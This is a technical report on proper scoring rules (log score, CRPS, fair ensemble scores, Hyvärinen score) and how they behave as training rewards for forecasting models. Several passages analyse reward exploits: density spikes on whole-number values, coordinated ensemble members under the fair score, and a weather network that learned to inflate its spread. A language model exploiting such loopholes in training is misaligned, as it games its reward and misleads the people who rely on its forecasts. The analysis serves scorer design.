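A similar spike can appear even when the true distribution has a density. Suppose a statistician fits a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) to 100 measurements from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. One component has weight 0.99 and matches the true curve. The other has weight 0.01 and standard deviation 10⁻⁶, and is centred exactly on one of the measurements near the middle of the true curve.

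This mixture scores about 9.2 nats more than the true density on the chosen measurement. On each of the other 99 it scores 0.01 nats less, because the main component has lost 1% of its weight. The total gain is about 8.2 nats, and it grows without limit as the spike narrows. Maximum likelihood therefore has no solution here unless the statistician restricts the widths.

A new measurement has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing inside the spike, and everywhere else the mixture scores 0.01 nats less than the true density. The true density still has the highest expected log score, as the theorem guarantees. The failure comes from treating the average over 100 known points as that expectation. The sample average is an expected score under a distribution that puts probability 0.01 on each measurement, and such a distribution has no density.

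Testing on fresh data exposes a collapsed mixture but not spikes on whole numbers, because new whole numbers will land on the spikes too. Statisticians usually prevent the collapse by setting a minimum width for components or penalizing very narrow ones. Both methods exclude some honest reports if the true distribution has a very narrow peak.

### Three remedies and their costs

One remedy for rounded data is to score the probability of an interval. If the recorded value is 7, the scorer takes the logarithm of the area under the reported density from 6.5 to 7.5. This is the log score for a finite or countable list of outcomes, so it cannot exceed 0, and narrowing a spike that already lies inside the interval does not change it. Metaculus does much the same on questions with discrete answers, replacing the density with the probability of each answer.

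The scorer must know how coarsely the data are rounded and must calculate areas under the reported density, which is harder for a complicated density than evaluating it at one point. The intervals must also be fixed beforehand. If outcomes are unrounded and each interval is centred on the value that occurs, the best report is narrower than the true distribution, because the interval already blurs the report.

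Another remedy is to add noise to the data so that they have a density. The scorer draws a random number between −0.5 and 0.5, adds it to the recorded whole number, and evaluates the reported density at the result. In the example with ten values, the noisy outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 to 10.5, and the honest report is a flat density of 0.1. Researchers who trained density models on digital images in the 2010s used this method, which they called dequantisation. Pixel brightness is typically a whole number from 0 to 255, so without the noise a model could improve its score by concentrating density on those 256 values.

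The noise makes individual scores more variable, and it makes the model fit a flat density within each interval, which has nothing to do with the image. A density of 0.15 on one half of an interval and 0.05 on the other gives the whole number the same probability as a flat 0.1, but its average score is −2.45 instead of −2.30. The average log score over the noise can never exceed the logarithm of the interval's probability. The noise must also be as wide as the gap between whole numbers. If it covers only a hundredth of that gap, the model can still score 2.30 nats with spikes of that width.

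Scorers can also limit the height of the density. Metaculus keeps densities between 0.01 and about 35, on a scale where a flat forecast over the question's range has a density of 1. It does this partly by adding a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every forecast. Its baseline score, a rescaled log score on which a flat forecast gets 0, then ranges from −230 to +183 on continuous questions.

The score remains proper for beliefs that respect the limits, but forecasters can't exactly report beliefs that violate them. A bell curve peaks above 35 if its standard deviation is less than about 1.1% of the range. A limit also reduces the gain from spikes but doesn't remove it. The table shows the expected score, in nats, when each remedy is applied to the ten equally likely whole numbers.

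| How the scorer treats the report | Flat density from 0.5 to 10.5 | Spikes on the whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the recorded value | −2.30 | 11.51 at a width of 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of the unit interval | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Density after adding noise of width 1 | −2.30 | minus infinity |
| Density capped at 35 times the flat level | −2.30 | 1.25 at the narrowest width allowed |

Under the cap, spikes still score 3.56 nats higher than the flat report. A cap alone is therefore a weak safeguard for a reward, since a model in training can learn to report the maximum density at every value the data can take.

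### Should the rest of the report count?

The log score depends only on the reported density's value at the outcome, a property called locality. Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, any proper score with this property is a constant times the logarithm of that value, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. The same is true for lists of three or more outcomes.

To see why, let the score be s(q(x)), and suppose a forecaster moves a little probability from one value to another. Extra density at x raises the expected score at a rate of p(x)s′(q(x)). If the honest report is best, this rate must be the same everywhere when q = p, since otherwise the forecaster could gain by moving probability to where the rate is higher. So p·s′(p) is a constant a, and s(p) = a log p plus another constant. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) uses a weaker condition, which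 lets a score also depend on the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) calls the log score "strictly local" to distinguish it from scores that satisfy only the weaker condition.

Bernardo argued that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to a small interval around the true value, a principle called locality. Du adds practical reasons for using the log score. A lead of 0.69 nats, or one bit, means that one forecast typically gave twice as much density to the actual outcome as the other. The score also measures how fast a gambler's fortune would grow if they spread all their money over the outcomes in proportion to the forecast.

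Scoring rules without locality can give a higher score to the forecast that assigned less density to the actual outcome. Du compares two bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, under the spherical score. If the outcome is 1.5, the narrow forecast assigned it 1.7 times as much density as the wide one, but it scores 0.24 and the wide one scores 0.32. Du proves that such reversals can occur no matter how large the ratio of the two densities is.

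A reversal on one outcome does not make a score improper, because propriety concerns averages. Du's examples matter more when every available forecast is wrong, as is usually the case. Suppose the truth has a standard deviation of 1 and the two forecasts have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. On average, the wide forecast does better under the log score, the two tie under the spherical score, and the narrow forecast does better under the continuous ranked probability score, which uses the whole distribution. Which ranking is right depends on how much each kind of error harms the people who use the forecast, and the definition of a proper score does not determine that.

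Atmospheric scientists have objected to locality since at least 1969 because it gives no credit for near misses. In an example on the discussion site LessWrong, two forecasters give the same probability to the number of goals actually scored in a football match. They receive the same log score, although one also gave substantial probability to numbers far from the result. The objection is weaker for a report with a single smooth peak, since moving the peak closer to the outcome also raises the density there. Gneiting and Raftery consider credit for near misses most desirable when forecasts tend to have several peaks.

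Waghmare and Ziegel raise the related complaint that the log score harshly penalises a forecast whose density is too low at any observation, even if the forecast is close overall. A single outcome with a reported density of zero makes the average score minus infinity. Metaculus's uniform layer prevents this but also removes the incentive to distinguish an unlikely outcome from an impossible one.

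Spikes also raise scores that are not local. The Brier score's counterpart for densities, 2q(x) − ∫q², depends on the entire curve. For the ten spikes it equals 0.1/ε, or 100,000 at a width of 10⁻⁶, against 0.1 for the flat report. The spherical score rises from 0.32 to 316. Like the log score, both use density with respect to length, which has no upper limit when the outcomes can fall only on a few points. Gneiting and Raftery note that the problem disappears if the scorer uses cumulative probabilities instead, because the reported probability of a value at or below any threshold cannot exceed 1.

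## The continuous ranked probability score, from 1976

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses cumulative probabilities instead of densities. Waghmare and Ziegel trace it to a 1976 paper by James Matheson and Robert Winkler, and describe it as meteorology's most popular score for real-valued quantities. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and others now also train forecasting models on it. These models output a few sampled values instead of a whole distribution, and the version of the score for such samples has a loophole that the original lacks.

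### A Brier score at every threshold

Suppose the forecaster has to predict tomorrow's temperature. For any threshold t, "at most t degrees" is a yes-or-no event, and the report gives it the probability F(t), which is the area under the reported density to the left of t. The CRPS takes the single-number Brier score of each of these forecasts and adds them up over all thresholds:

S(F, y) = −∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt.

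The symbol 1{y ≤ t} stands for 1 if the outcome y is at or below t, and for 0 otherwise.

Let G be the true cumulative distribution. As in the rain example, the forecaster loses on average the squared difference between report and truth at each threshold, on top of an amount that no report can avoid. The expected score is therefore

−∫ (F − G)² dt − ∫ G(1 − G) dt.

The second integral does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only if F = G.

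In the example with ten equally likely whole numbers, spikes a millionth wide beat a flat density by nearly 14 nats under the log score. Under the CRPS, the spikes average −1.650 and the flat density −1.658. The spikes still score slightly better, which is correct because the outcomes are whole numbers.

The score has the same unit as the quantity being forecast. If a forecaster names a single temperature x and the outcome is y, the score is −|x − y|, because the forecast's cumulative distribution F and the outcome's step function differ by 1 between x and y and are equal elsewhere. A meteorologist can therefore compare a single-value forecast with a probabilistic one in degrees.

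### The same score from distances

The CRPS also has a form without thresholds, which statisticians call the kernel form:

S(F, y) = ½E|X − X′| − E|X − y|.

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the report, and E is the average over such draws. The second term penalizes the forecaster by the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The first term adds back half the average distance between two draws. Without it, the best report would be a single value, the forecaster's median.

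The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate them. A threshold t separates two independent draws with probability 2F(1 − F), so ½E|X − X′| = ∫ F(1 − F) dt. It separates X from the outcome y with probability F if t is below y, and 1 − F otherwise. Subtracting this probability from F(1 − F) gives F(1 − F) − F = −F² below the outcome and F(1 − F) − (1 − F) = −(1 − F)² above it, which are the Brier scores again.

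Two draws from a standard normal distribution are 1.128 apart on average. If outcomes follow that distribution, reporting it honestly gives an expected score of 0.564 − 1.128 = −0.564. Reporting a standard deviation of 2 instead lowers the expected score to −0.656, and reporting 0.5 lowers it to −0.610.

Weather forecasters usually have no formula for F. They run a simulation M times from slightly different starting points and hand in the results x₁, …, x_M, known as an ensemble. The third form of the score replaces the averages with sums over its members:

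(1/2M²) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ| − (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y|.

This is exactly the threshold score of a step function that rises by 1/M at each member. If the members are independent draws from F, the score approaches S(F, y) as M grows.

### Distributions without a mean

The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has no mean, because its tails are so heavy that the average of its draws does not converge as more are taken. For a Cauchy report, both terms of the kernel form are infinite, so their difference is undefined. The threshold form still gives a finite score for a single outcome, which is −0.44 if the outcome falls at the centre of the standard curve.

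If the truth is a Cauchy distribution, ∫ G(1 − G) dt is infinite, so the expected score is minus infinity for every report. The honest report therefore only ties with the others. The reports can sometimes be made comparable again by subtracting the score that a fixed reference report, such as a normal distribution, gets on the same outcome. The subtracted amount depends only on the outcome, and in this case the infinite parts cancel.

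The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery describe, can cover a wider class of distributions than the continuous ranked probability score. It replaces each distance in the kernel form with a power of that distance, |x − y|^β, for some β between 0 and 2. It requires only that the average of |X|^β be finite, so β = ½ admits the Cauchy distribution. It also works for lists of numbers, using the straight-line distance between two lists. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring rules* (2026) uses energy scores that treat a variable's values across a whole weather map as one such list.

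A bounded kernel removes the restriction. One example is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which measures the similarity of two values and always lies between 0 and 1. The report's score is then E k(X, y) − ½E k(X, X′). Both terms are always finite, and the score is strictly proper for all distributions on the real line, but it barely distinguishes a miss by 10 units from a miss by 100.

### Weights that do not sum to 1

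Some forecasters attach a weight to each ensemble member. A scorer who uses the kernel form then computes ½Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖ|xⱼ − xₖ| − Σⱼ wⱼ|xⱼ − y|. If the weights sum to m instead of 1, the refund grows with m² and the charge only with m. When the truth is a standard bell curve and the report has the same shape, the expected score is

0.564m² − 1.128m.

This is a parabola with its lowest point at m = 1, so the valid total scores worst. The table compares this form with the threshold form and the bounded kernel.

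| Sum of weights, m | Kernel form | Threshold form, thresholds from −5 to 5 | Bounded kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.00 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.564 | −0.564 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0 | −5.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.69 | −18.3 | −0.866 |

The proof that the forms agree assumes that the probability above a threshold is 1 − F. It fails for these weights because their total above the threshold is m − F.

The threshold form needs no such step. Its expected score is a constant minus ∫ (F − G)² dt for any reported curve F, even one that rises above 1 or slopes downwards, so reporting the true curve G still gives the highest expected score. The table covers only −5 to 5 because, over the whole line, a curve that levels off at 2 instead of 1 would score minus infinity. The expected bounded-kernel score is likewise a constant minus half a squared distance between report and truth, whatever total probability the report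 assigns.

A scorer who prefers the kernel form can divide the weights by their sum, or ignore them and give each of the M members a weight of 1/M. Once the weights sum to 1, the kernel and threshold forms agree again, even if some weights are negative.

### Fair scores for ensembles

When M is small, the ensemble form understates the spread of the distribution from which the members came, because its double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero. Ferro calculated the effect in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* for members drawn independently from a bell curve, when the truth has a standard deviation of 1. The expected score is highest when the curve's standard deviation is 0.38 with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight, so tuning a small ensemble on this score would make it overconfident.

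The remedy is to divide the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². The average score over independent draws then equals the CRPS of their distribution for any M ≥ 2. Ferro reports that this modestly improved the scores of two real seasonal rainfall forecasts, from −51 to −49 and from −42 to −39 millimetres a month, and left their order unchanged.

Ferro calls a score fair if, when the ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution, the best distribution to draw from is the true one. The definition assumes the members are drawn at random, but it does not make random drawing the forecaster's best choice. Ferro points out that no score could do that. For any true distribution, a forecaster can work out which values have the highest expected score and submit those.

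### A pair that always scores 0

With two members, the fair score is

½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ − y| − |x₂ − y|).

If the outcome lies between the two members, the last two distances add up to the first and the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is minus the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. The maximum is therefore 0, and a forecaster can guarantee this score by placing one member below every plausible outcome and the other above.

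The next table gives expected scores when the truth is a standard bell curve. The "plain" score is the one that divides by 2M².

| The two members | Fair score | Plain score |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | −0.798 | −0.798 |
| Independent draws from the truth | −0.564 | −0.846 |
| −0.674 and 0.674, the quartiles | −0.298 | −0.636 |
| −3 and 3 | −0.001 | −1.501 |
| −10 and 10 | 0.000 | −5.000 |

The pair at −10 and 10 gets the best possible fair score and would get the same score when forecasting almost any quantity near zero, so it gives almost no information about the outcome.

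The trick depends on coordination between the members. If each member is instead drawn independently, with equal chances of −10 and 10, the two land on opposite sides half the time and score 0. The other half of the time they land on the same side and score about −10. The average is therefore about −5, far below the −0.564 from honest forecasting.

Running a model twice with separate random seeds makes the draws independent, but both runs must also get the same input. If the prompt tells a language model whether it is writing member 1 or member 2, the model can learn to write a low number for one and a high number for the other. The draws are still independent, but they come from different distributions, and the pair earns 0 again. Asking for all the members in a single text does not even make the draws independent, because the model can choose each number based on the ones before it.

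For a single text, the plain score is the safer choice. It treats the list as a step function, which is a valid cumulative distribution, so no list can score better on average than the true distribution. Ferro cites a 2012 result of Jochen Bröcker that the best list of M values is the set of quantiles at the evenly spaced probabilities (i − ½)/M. With two members these are the lower and upper quartiles, as in the table. The scorer has to interpret such a list as a coarse summary of the forecast instead of a random sample.

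Ferro shows that a fair score can allow for dependence between ensemble members only in some cases. If the members forecast a yes-or-no event and every pair has the same known correlation, an adjusted Brier score is fair. For another simple kind of dependence, the only fair scores ignore the ensemble. The scorer also has to know the dependence beforehand, because estimating the correlation from the ensemble makes the score unfair.

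### A network that learned to spread its members

Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score*, found this failure in networks that correct the systematic errors of weather forecasts. Roberts first analysed a simple correction that shifts an ensemble and stretches it around its average. The starting ensemble needed no correction because it was already reliable, meaning its spread matched the typical error of its average. With three members, the correction that maximises the fair score still raised the expected score from −0.564 to −0.446, by making the spread 2.45 times the error. With ten members, the ratio was 1.24. With two members, there is no best correction because more stretching always raises the expected score.

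Roberts then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ECMWF forecasts of weekly average temperature from 1959 to 2017. Its attention mechanism adjusted each ensemble member using the others. When trained on nine members, it scored slightly better on 2021–2023 data than a network that shared no information between members, but its spread was about 20% larger than its error. When trained on three members, it scored much better still, but its spread was 2.8 times its error, and both its spread and its error grew to roughly ten times their original size.

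Testing the network on a larger ensemble exposed the problem. After Roberts removed the effect of average biases, the network trained on nine members seemed to improve nine-member forecasts of weeks 2 to 6, but it made 100-member forecasts worse. Testing on new data did not expose the problem, because the network could coordinate its members on those forecasts too. Comparing spread with error also reveals the problem and needs no extra members.

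To fix this, Roberts processed each member separately and applied attention across the weeks of that member's forecast. The results were nearly the same whether training used three members or nine, and the spread stayed close to the error. But the network has to correct each member without seeing the rest of the ensemble, and the change slightly worsened the bias-adjusted forecasts for the first week.

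### Weather models trained on the score

In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained ECMWF's forecasting model, a network with 229 million parameters, to predict the global weather six hours ahead. For each date, they ran two or four copies with the same parameters and starting weather, but gave each copy its own random noise so that their forecasts would differ. The loss compared the resulting ensemble with a single reconstruction of the actual weather.

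They found a different weakness in the fair score. If all members but one equal the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. With two members, this is the earlier case of the pair, with the outcome at one end of the interval between them. Exact equality is rare in ordinary arithmetic, but networks often train with 16-bit numbers, whose coarse rounding makes it more likely.

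Lang and colleagues therefore used an "almost fair" score, which is 95% fair score and 5% plain score. With two members, a stray member lowers the score by 0.0125 for each unit of distance from the outcome. This is enough to pull it back, but it hardly deters coordination. Independent honest draws from a standard bell curve average −0.578, while a pair fixed at −2.24 and 2.24 averages −0.065. The separate noise protects the model from such coordination.

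Lang and colleagues compared their new model's 50-member forecasts with those of ECMWF's physics-based system for February to September 2024. The new model's scores were 5–20% better for most upper-air variables, though they could be worse where the pressure was 100 hectopascals or less. Its spread was too large for some variables outside the tropics. Coordination among members can also cause excess spread, but the explanation Lang and colleagues suggest is likelier here. They started the forecasts from perturbed conditions designed for the physics-based system, which has larger errors. In first tests, revised perturbations improved the match between spread and error.

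The model went into daily operation on 1 July 2025, when ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% for measures including surface temperature. According to ECMWF's newsletter, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have adopted CRPS-based training for their own weather models. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, a second version replaced the first in May 2026 and uses a loss that works at several spatial scales. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) introduced this loss in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score optimisation*, and still used the almost fair CRPS within it, with the same 95% weight.

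In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) generated weather forecasts much as a language model generates text. They encoded each day's global weather as 37,800 discrete codes and trained a transformer to predict the next day's codes. They then fine-tuned it on the two-member fair score, sampling two independent forecasts each time. The first stage of fine-tuning took 500 updates on one-day forecasts. The second used two-day forecasts, and they kept the version after 625 updates.

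On 1,081 test forecasts with eight members each, fine-tuning raised the fair score at day 15 from −0.2476 to −0.2421. GenCast, a slower model from Google DeepMind, scored −0.2400. The fine-tuned model trailed GenCast by more at day 1, when fine-tuning raised its score from −0.0602 to −0.0584 and GenCast scored −0.0510. Because the members are independent samples, these gains do not come from coordination within a pair.

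Li and colleagues approximated the gradient of the CRPS with respect to the model's parameters, as with an ordinary loss. They used reinforcement learning, with GRPO, only for rewards that do not allow this, such as the overlap between predicted and actual heat extremes.

### A score over fixed bins

When a language model has to state its forecast in text, a short list of bins avoids both sampling and infinite tails. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to predict how fast a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, would run compared with a reference version. The model reads the code and gives a probability for each of eight ranges of speedup, from much slower to much faster. Its reward is 1 point if the bin it rates most likely is correct, plus 1 − C, where

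C = (1/7) Σ (F_k − 1{y ≤ k})², for k = 1 to 7.

Here y is the number of the correct bin and F_k is the total probability of bins 1 to k. An answer that the scoring program cannot read gets 0. The point for the correct bin is a proper score and 1 − C is strictly proper, so their sum is strictly proper for lists that sum to 1. Extra probability in one of the first seven bins distorts the totals F_k and lowers the expected value of 1 − C, but extra probability in the eighth bin does not change C.

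If the correct bin is the fifth, the penalty is 1/7, or 0.14, for putting all the probability on the fourth and 0.57 for putting it all on the first. Khan and colleagues also trained a version with a Brier score, scaled so that either mistake gets a penalty of 1, and a version rewarded only for the correct bin. They tested all three on 480 kernels from six tasks. The table shows changes from the untrained model. "Calibration error" is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, and "speedup recovered" measures how close a search gets to the fastest kernel if it tests only the model's top-ranked candidates.

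| Reward | Calibration error (0.441 before training) | Speedup recovered (82.9% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bin only | −0.031 | −1.29 points |
| Correct bin and CRPS | −0.025 | −1.05 points |
| Correct bin and Brier score | −0.106 | +2.06 points |

Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since credit for near misses should help a model to rank candidates. The differences in speedup are weak evidence, because the untrained model's result had a standard deviation of 3.85 points over three repeats. The Brier version's advantage in calibration is much larger than the corresponding standard deviation of 0.011. However, this calibration measure uses only the probability of the top bin and gives no credit for near misses, so it suits the Brier score better. The scaling may also matter. The penalty for a confident miss by one bin is 0.14 under the CRPS and 1 under the Brier score,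 but both versions give the same point for the correct bin, so the CRPS had less influence on the total reward.

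## The Hyvärinen score, from 2005

A scorer checks a report's mass by adding up its values. This is easy for a finite list, but for a density over dozens of quantities the sum becomes an integral that is usually impractical to compute. In *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, Hyvärinen (2005) showed how to fit such densities without knowing their mass.

### A density without its constant

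Many statistical models specify a positive function f(x) rather than a density. The density is f(x)/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the area or volume under f. Hyvärinen's main example was a model of image patches, 8 pixels by 8. With only ten brightness levels per pixel, summing f over all possible patches would take 10⁶⁴ terms. Statisticians estimated Z by random sampling, which was very slow, or used approximations that could be poor.

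The logarithm of the density is log f(x) − log Z. Since log Z does not depend on x, it does not affect the slope. Hyvärinen therefore proposed fitting a model by matching the slope of its log density to that of the true log density. Statisticians also call this slope the "score", so the method is called score matching. In this report, "slope" means the derivative and "score" means the number the forecaster receives.

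Written as a reward, the Hyvärinen score of a report q when the outcome is x is

S(q, x) = −( Δ log q(x) + ½ |∇ log q(x)|² ).

Here ∇ log q is the list of slopes of the log density, one for each quantity, and Δ log q is the sum of the corresponding second derivatives, or curvatures. With a single quantity, the score is minus the curvature, minus half the squared slope, both taken at the outcome.

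If the report is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ, the slope at x is −x/σ² and the curvature is −1/σ², so the score is

1/σ² − x²/(2σ⁴).

The first term rewards a sharp peak, and the second penalises an outcome that falls where the reported log density is steep. If the true standard deviation is 1, reporting it honestly gives an expected score of 0.5, while reporting 2 gives 0.22 and reporting 0.5 gives −4. Without the first term, the best report would be flat.

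The score depends on the unit of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every score by 10,000. This makes no difference for one quantity, but if a reward adds up scores for several quantities, the choice of units determines how much each one counts.

### Integration by parts

Let p be the true density of a single quantity, t the slope of log p, and s the slope of log q. A prime marks a derivative, so the curvature of log q is s′. The expected score is

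−∫ p s′ dx − ½ ∫ p s² dx.

The first integral contains the curvature of the report, which we can remove by integration by parts:

∫ p s′ dx = [p s] − ∫ p′ s dx.

This step requires smoothness. If log q has a kink, its slope s jumps there, and the formula fails because s′ leaves out the jump.

The square brackets stand for the value of p s at the upper end of the range minus its value at the lower end. The proof requires this boundary term to be zero. It usually is when the range is the whole real line, because p shrinks towards zero in both directions faster than s grows.

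Since p′ = p t, the expected score is now ∫ p s t dx − ½ ∫ p s² dx. Completing the square gives

½ ∫ p t² dx − ½ ∫ p (s − t)² dx.

The expected square of each slope must be finite, since otherwise this would subtract one infinite quantity from another. The first integral does not depend on the report. The second is never negative and is zero for the honest report, so the score is proper.

Strict propriety also requires that the second integral be zero only when q = p. If the integral is zero, the slopes of log q and log p agree wherever p is positive. If p is positive on the whole line, log q and log p can then differ only by a constant, which is 0 because both densities integrate to 1.

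The proof uses the report's mass only in this last step. Without a requirement on mass, every positive multiple of the honest report ties with it, as under the spherical score, but no smooth report beats it, even one with infinite mass. For example, a report of 1 everywhere scores 0, and the report e^(x²/2) averages −1.5 when the truth is a standard bell curve.

*Local proper scoring rules of order two* defines a class of densities for which all the steps hold. These densities must be positive everywhere, have four continuous derivatives, fall off faster than any power of x, and meet some limits on how their slopes behave. The class includes all normal and logistic densities and finite mixtures of them, but excludes the Cauchy distribution.

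The Hyvärinen score is one of a large family. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, studied scores that depend on the reported density and its derivatives at the outcome. They constructed such scores for every even order of the highest derivative and showed that none exist for odd orders. Apart from any log score mixed into them, all these scores do not depend on the normalising constant.

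### An edge at zero

Waiting times cannot be negative, and their density is often highest at zero. The simplest example is the exponential density θe^(−θx) for positive x, where θ is the rate at which the awaited event occurs. Its log density is a straight line with slope −θ and no curvature, so the Hyvärinen score is

−½θ²,

whatever the outcome. As Parry and colleagues point out, fitting θ with this score always gives the nonsensical answer of 0. The data play no part.

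The boundary term causes this. At the edge, p is not zero, so the expected score gains the term p(0)s(0). If the true rate is λ, this term is −λθ, which cancels the part of the score that would have rewarded a correct θ.

A forecaster who is free to report other shapes can do much better than a flat line, because the extra term pays for a density that rises steeply from the edge. Suppose the true rate is 1, and consider the report whose log density is

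−x − 2.01e^(−100x).

This report is the true density with a narrow dip beside zero. It is 13% of the true density at the edge and within 2% of the true density beyond x = 0.05. Its log density is smooth for all positive x. The slope of the log density at the edge is 200, so the extra term adds 200 to the expected score, while the squared difference between the slopes subtracts only 100.5. The report's expected score is 100, compared with −0.5 for the honest report. Making the dip a tenth as wide raises the expected score to about 1,000, so there is no best report.

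The score can also fail when the density falls to zero at the edge of its domain. If the true density is xe^(−x), the expected squared slope of the log density is infinite, and so is the honest report's expected score. Every report proportional to x^b e^(−x) with b between 0 and 2 also has an infinite expected score, so the expected score cannot distinguish the honest report from the others.

### Weights that vanish at the edge

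The remedy is to give slopes near the edge less weight. For positive quantities, Hyvärinen proposed the weight x² in a 2007 paper. The score becomes

−( (x²s)′ + ½x²s² ),

and the boundary term becomes x²ps, which is zero at the edge as long as the slope there is finite. Parry and colleagues derive the same rule by applying the original score to log x, which can take any value on the line. The table shows expected scores when the true rate is 1.

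| Report | Original score | Score weighted by x² |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (θ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| θ = 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.75 |
| θ = 1 (honest) | −0.5 | 1 |
| θ = 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Honest, with a dip beside zero | 100 | 0.995 |

With the weight in place, a report could keep the boundary term above zero only if its slope grew like 1/x² near the edge, and the expected penalty for the slope would then be infinite.

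When there are several quantities, their range can have many edges. *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula, 2026) gives a recipe for convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The recipe is to choose a "barrier", a convex function whose curvature grows without limit towards the edge, and use the inverse of that curvature as the weight. On the positive line, the barrier −log x has curvature 1/x², so the weight is Hyvärinen's x². The barrier x log x gives the weight x. Near a flat face of a region in several dimensions, such a weight suppresses the slope across the face but keeps the slope along it, which still carries usable information.

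They tested both barriers on simulated data with ten quantities. The first test used a bell curve restricted to the region where all quantities are positive and sum to less than 1. With 800 samples, the barrier based on x log x estimated the centre with a median squared error of 0.0045, against 0.0070 for the best earlier method. In the second test, on the Dirichlet distribution for lists of proportions, the logarithmic barrier did best, with an error of 0.153 against 0.230. The x log x barrier was slightly worse than the best earlier method there, so the right weight depends on the model.

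The error also depends on how fast the weight vanishes. A weight that falls too quickly wastes samples near the edge and raises the error moderately. One that falls too slowly raises it much more, and in one test on the cut-off bell curve the error in the estimated spread was about ten times its minimum.

Weighting can make estimates less accurate even when it works. The original score is already valid on a bounded region if the slope of the log density across the edge is zero. In two such examples, Shetty and colleagues found that the original score generally gave more accurate estimates than either barrier. Weighting also requires knowing the region. When they fitted a cut-off bell curve on a ball surrounded by a separate shell, but used a barrier only for the outer edge, more data did not reduce the error in the estimated spread.

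### Zeros and separated clusters

Strict propriety can fail on the whole line too. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* adapts an example by Peter Huber with two mirror-image humps that meet at zero. The right-hand hump has the shape x⁵e^(−x)/120 and probability α, and the left-hand hump has probability 1 − α. Changing α multiplies each hump by a constant, so the slopes of the log density don't change, and every value of α has an expected score of 0.125. A forecaster who believes the quantity has a 90% chance of being positive therefore gets the same expected score by reporting 10%.

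The single point of zero density breaks the last step of the proof because it divides the line into two pieces, and log q and log p can differ by a different constant on each. Zhang, Key and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, prove that matching slopes identifies a density if the region where it is positive is connected, but not if that region consists of separate pieces.

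In practice, the density between two clusters need not be exactly zero. In *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) calculated how much a wrong report loses when the clusters are two well-separated bell curves.

| Truth | Report | Loss in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Half in each cluster | 40% in one, 60% in the other | 0.0000000012 |
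| Half in each cluster | 0.1% in one, 99.9% in the other | 0.00000076 |
| All in one cluster | 0.1% in that cluster, 99.9% in the other | 0.0000016 |

In the last row, the forecaster puts nearly all the probability where outcomes almost never occur, yet loses almost nothing in expected score. The score is strictly proper here, since both densities are positive everywhere, but no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference in score.

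In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two clusters with standard deviation 1 are centred on −5 and 5, with true weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A report that swaps the weights has noticeably different slopes from the true distribution only within about one unit of the midpoint. Only about 3 outcomes in 100,000 fall there, so the swap lowers the expected score by about 0.00001.

One workaround, from *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018), is to sort the data into clusters, fit each one separately, and weight the fits by the number of samples in each cluster. A scorer who knows the clusters beforehand could similarly ask the forecaster for the probability of each cluster and apply the Brier score to those probabilities.

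Zhang and colleagues propose filling the gap instead, by mixing the data with draws from a broad bell curve that covers all the clusters. They keep 80% of the weight on the original data, fit the slopes of the mixture, and then subtract the broad curve from the fitted density. On four clusters with weights from 0.1 to 0.4, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which fell from 3.52 to 0.17. On three concentric rings, it fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The subtraction requires the normalising constant of the fitted mixture. When the score is used as a training loss, estimating the constant once after training is enough, but a scorer checking reports this way would need a new estimate for each one.

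Wenliang and Kanagawa tried a different repair on a related measure that compares samples with a density. They added noise to the samples and flattened the density to match. This made the measure more sensitive to missing clusters, but it still could not reliably identify the correct weights. According to *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026), matching curvatures also fails to detect wrong weights, because multiplying the density of a separate cluster by a constant leaves every derivative of its log density unchanged.

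Diffusion models, widely used to generate images, learn the slopes of data at many levels of added noise. At high noise the clusters overlap, so their weights affect the slopes. But *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) shows that, at any fixed noise level, the training signal for the weights vanishes as the clusters move apart. *A Diffusive Classification Loss* warns that the problem may persist when a loss averages over noise levels, because the clusters are still separate at some of those levels.

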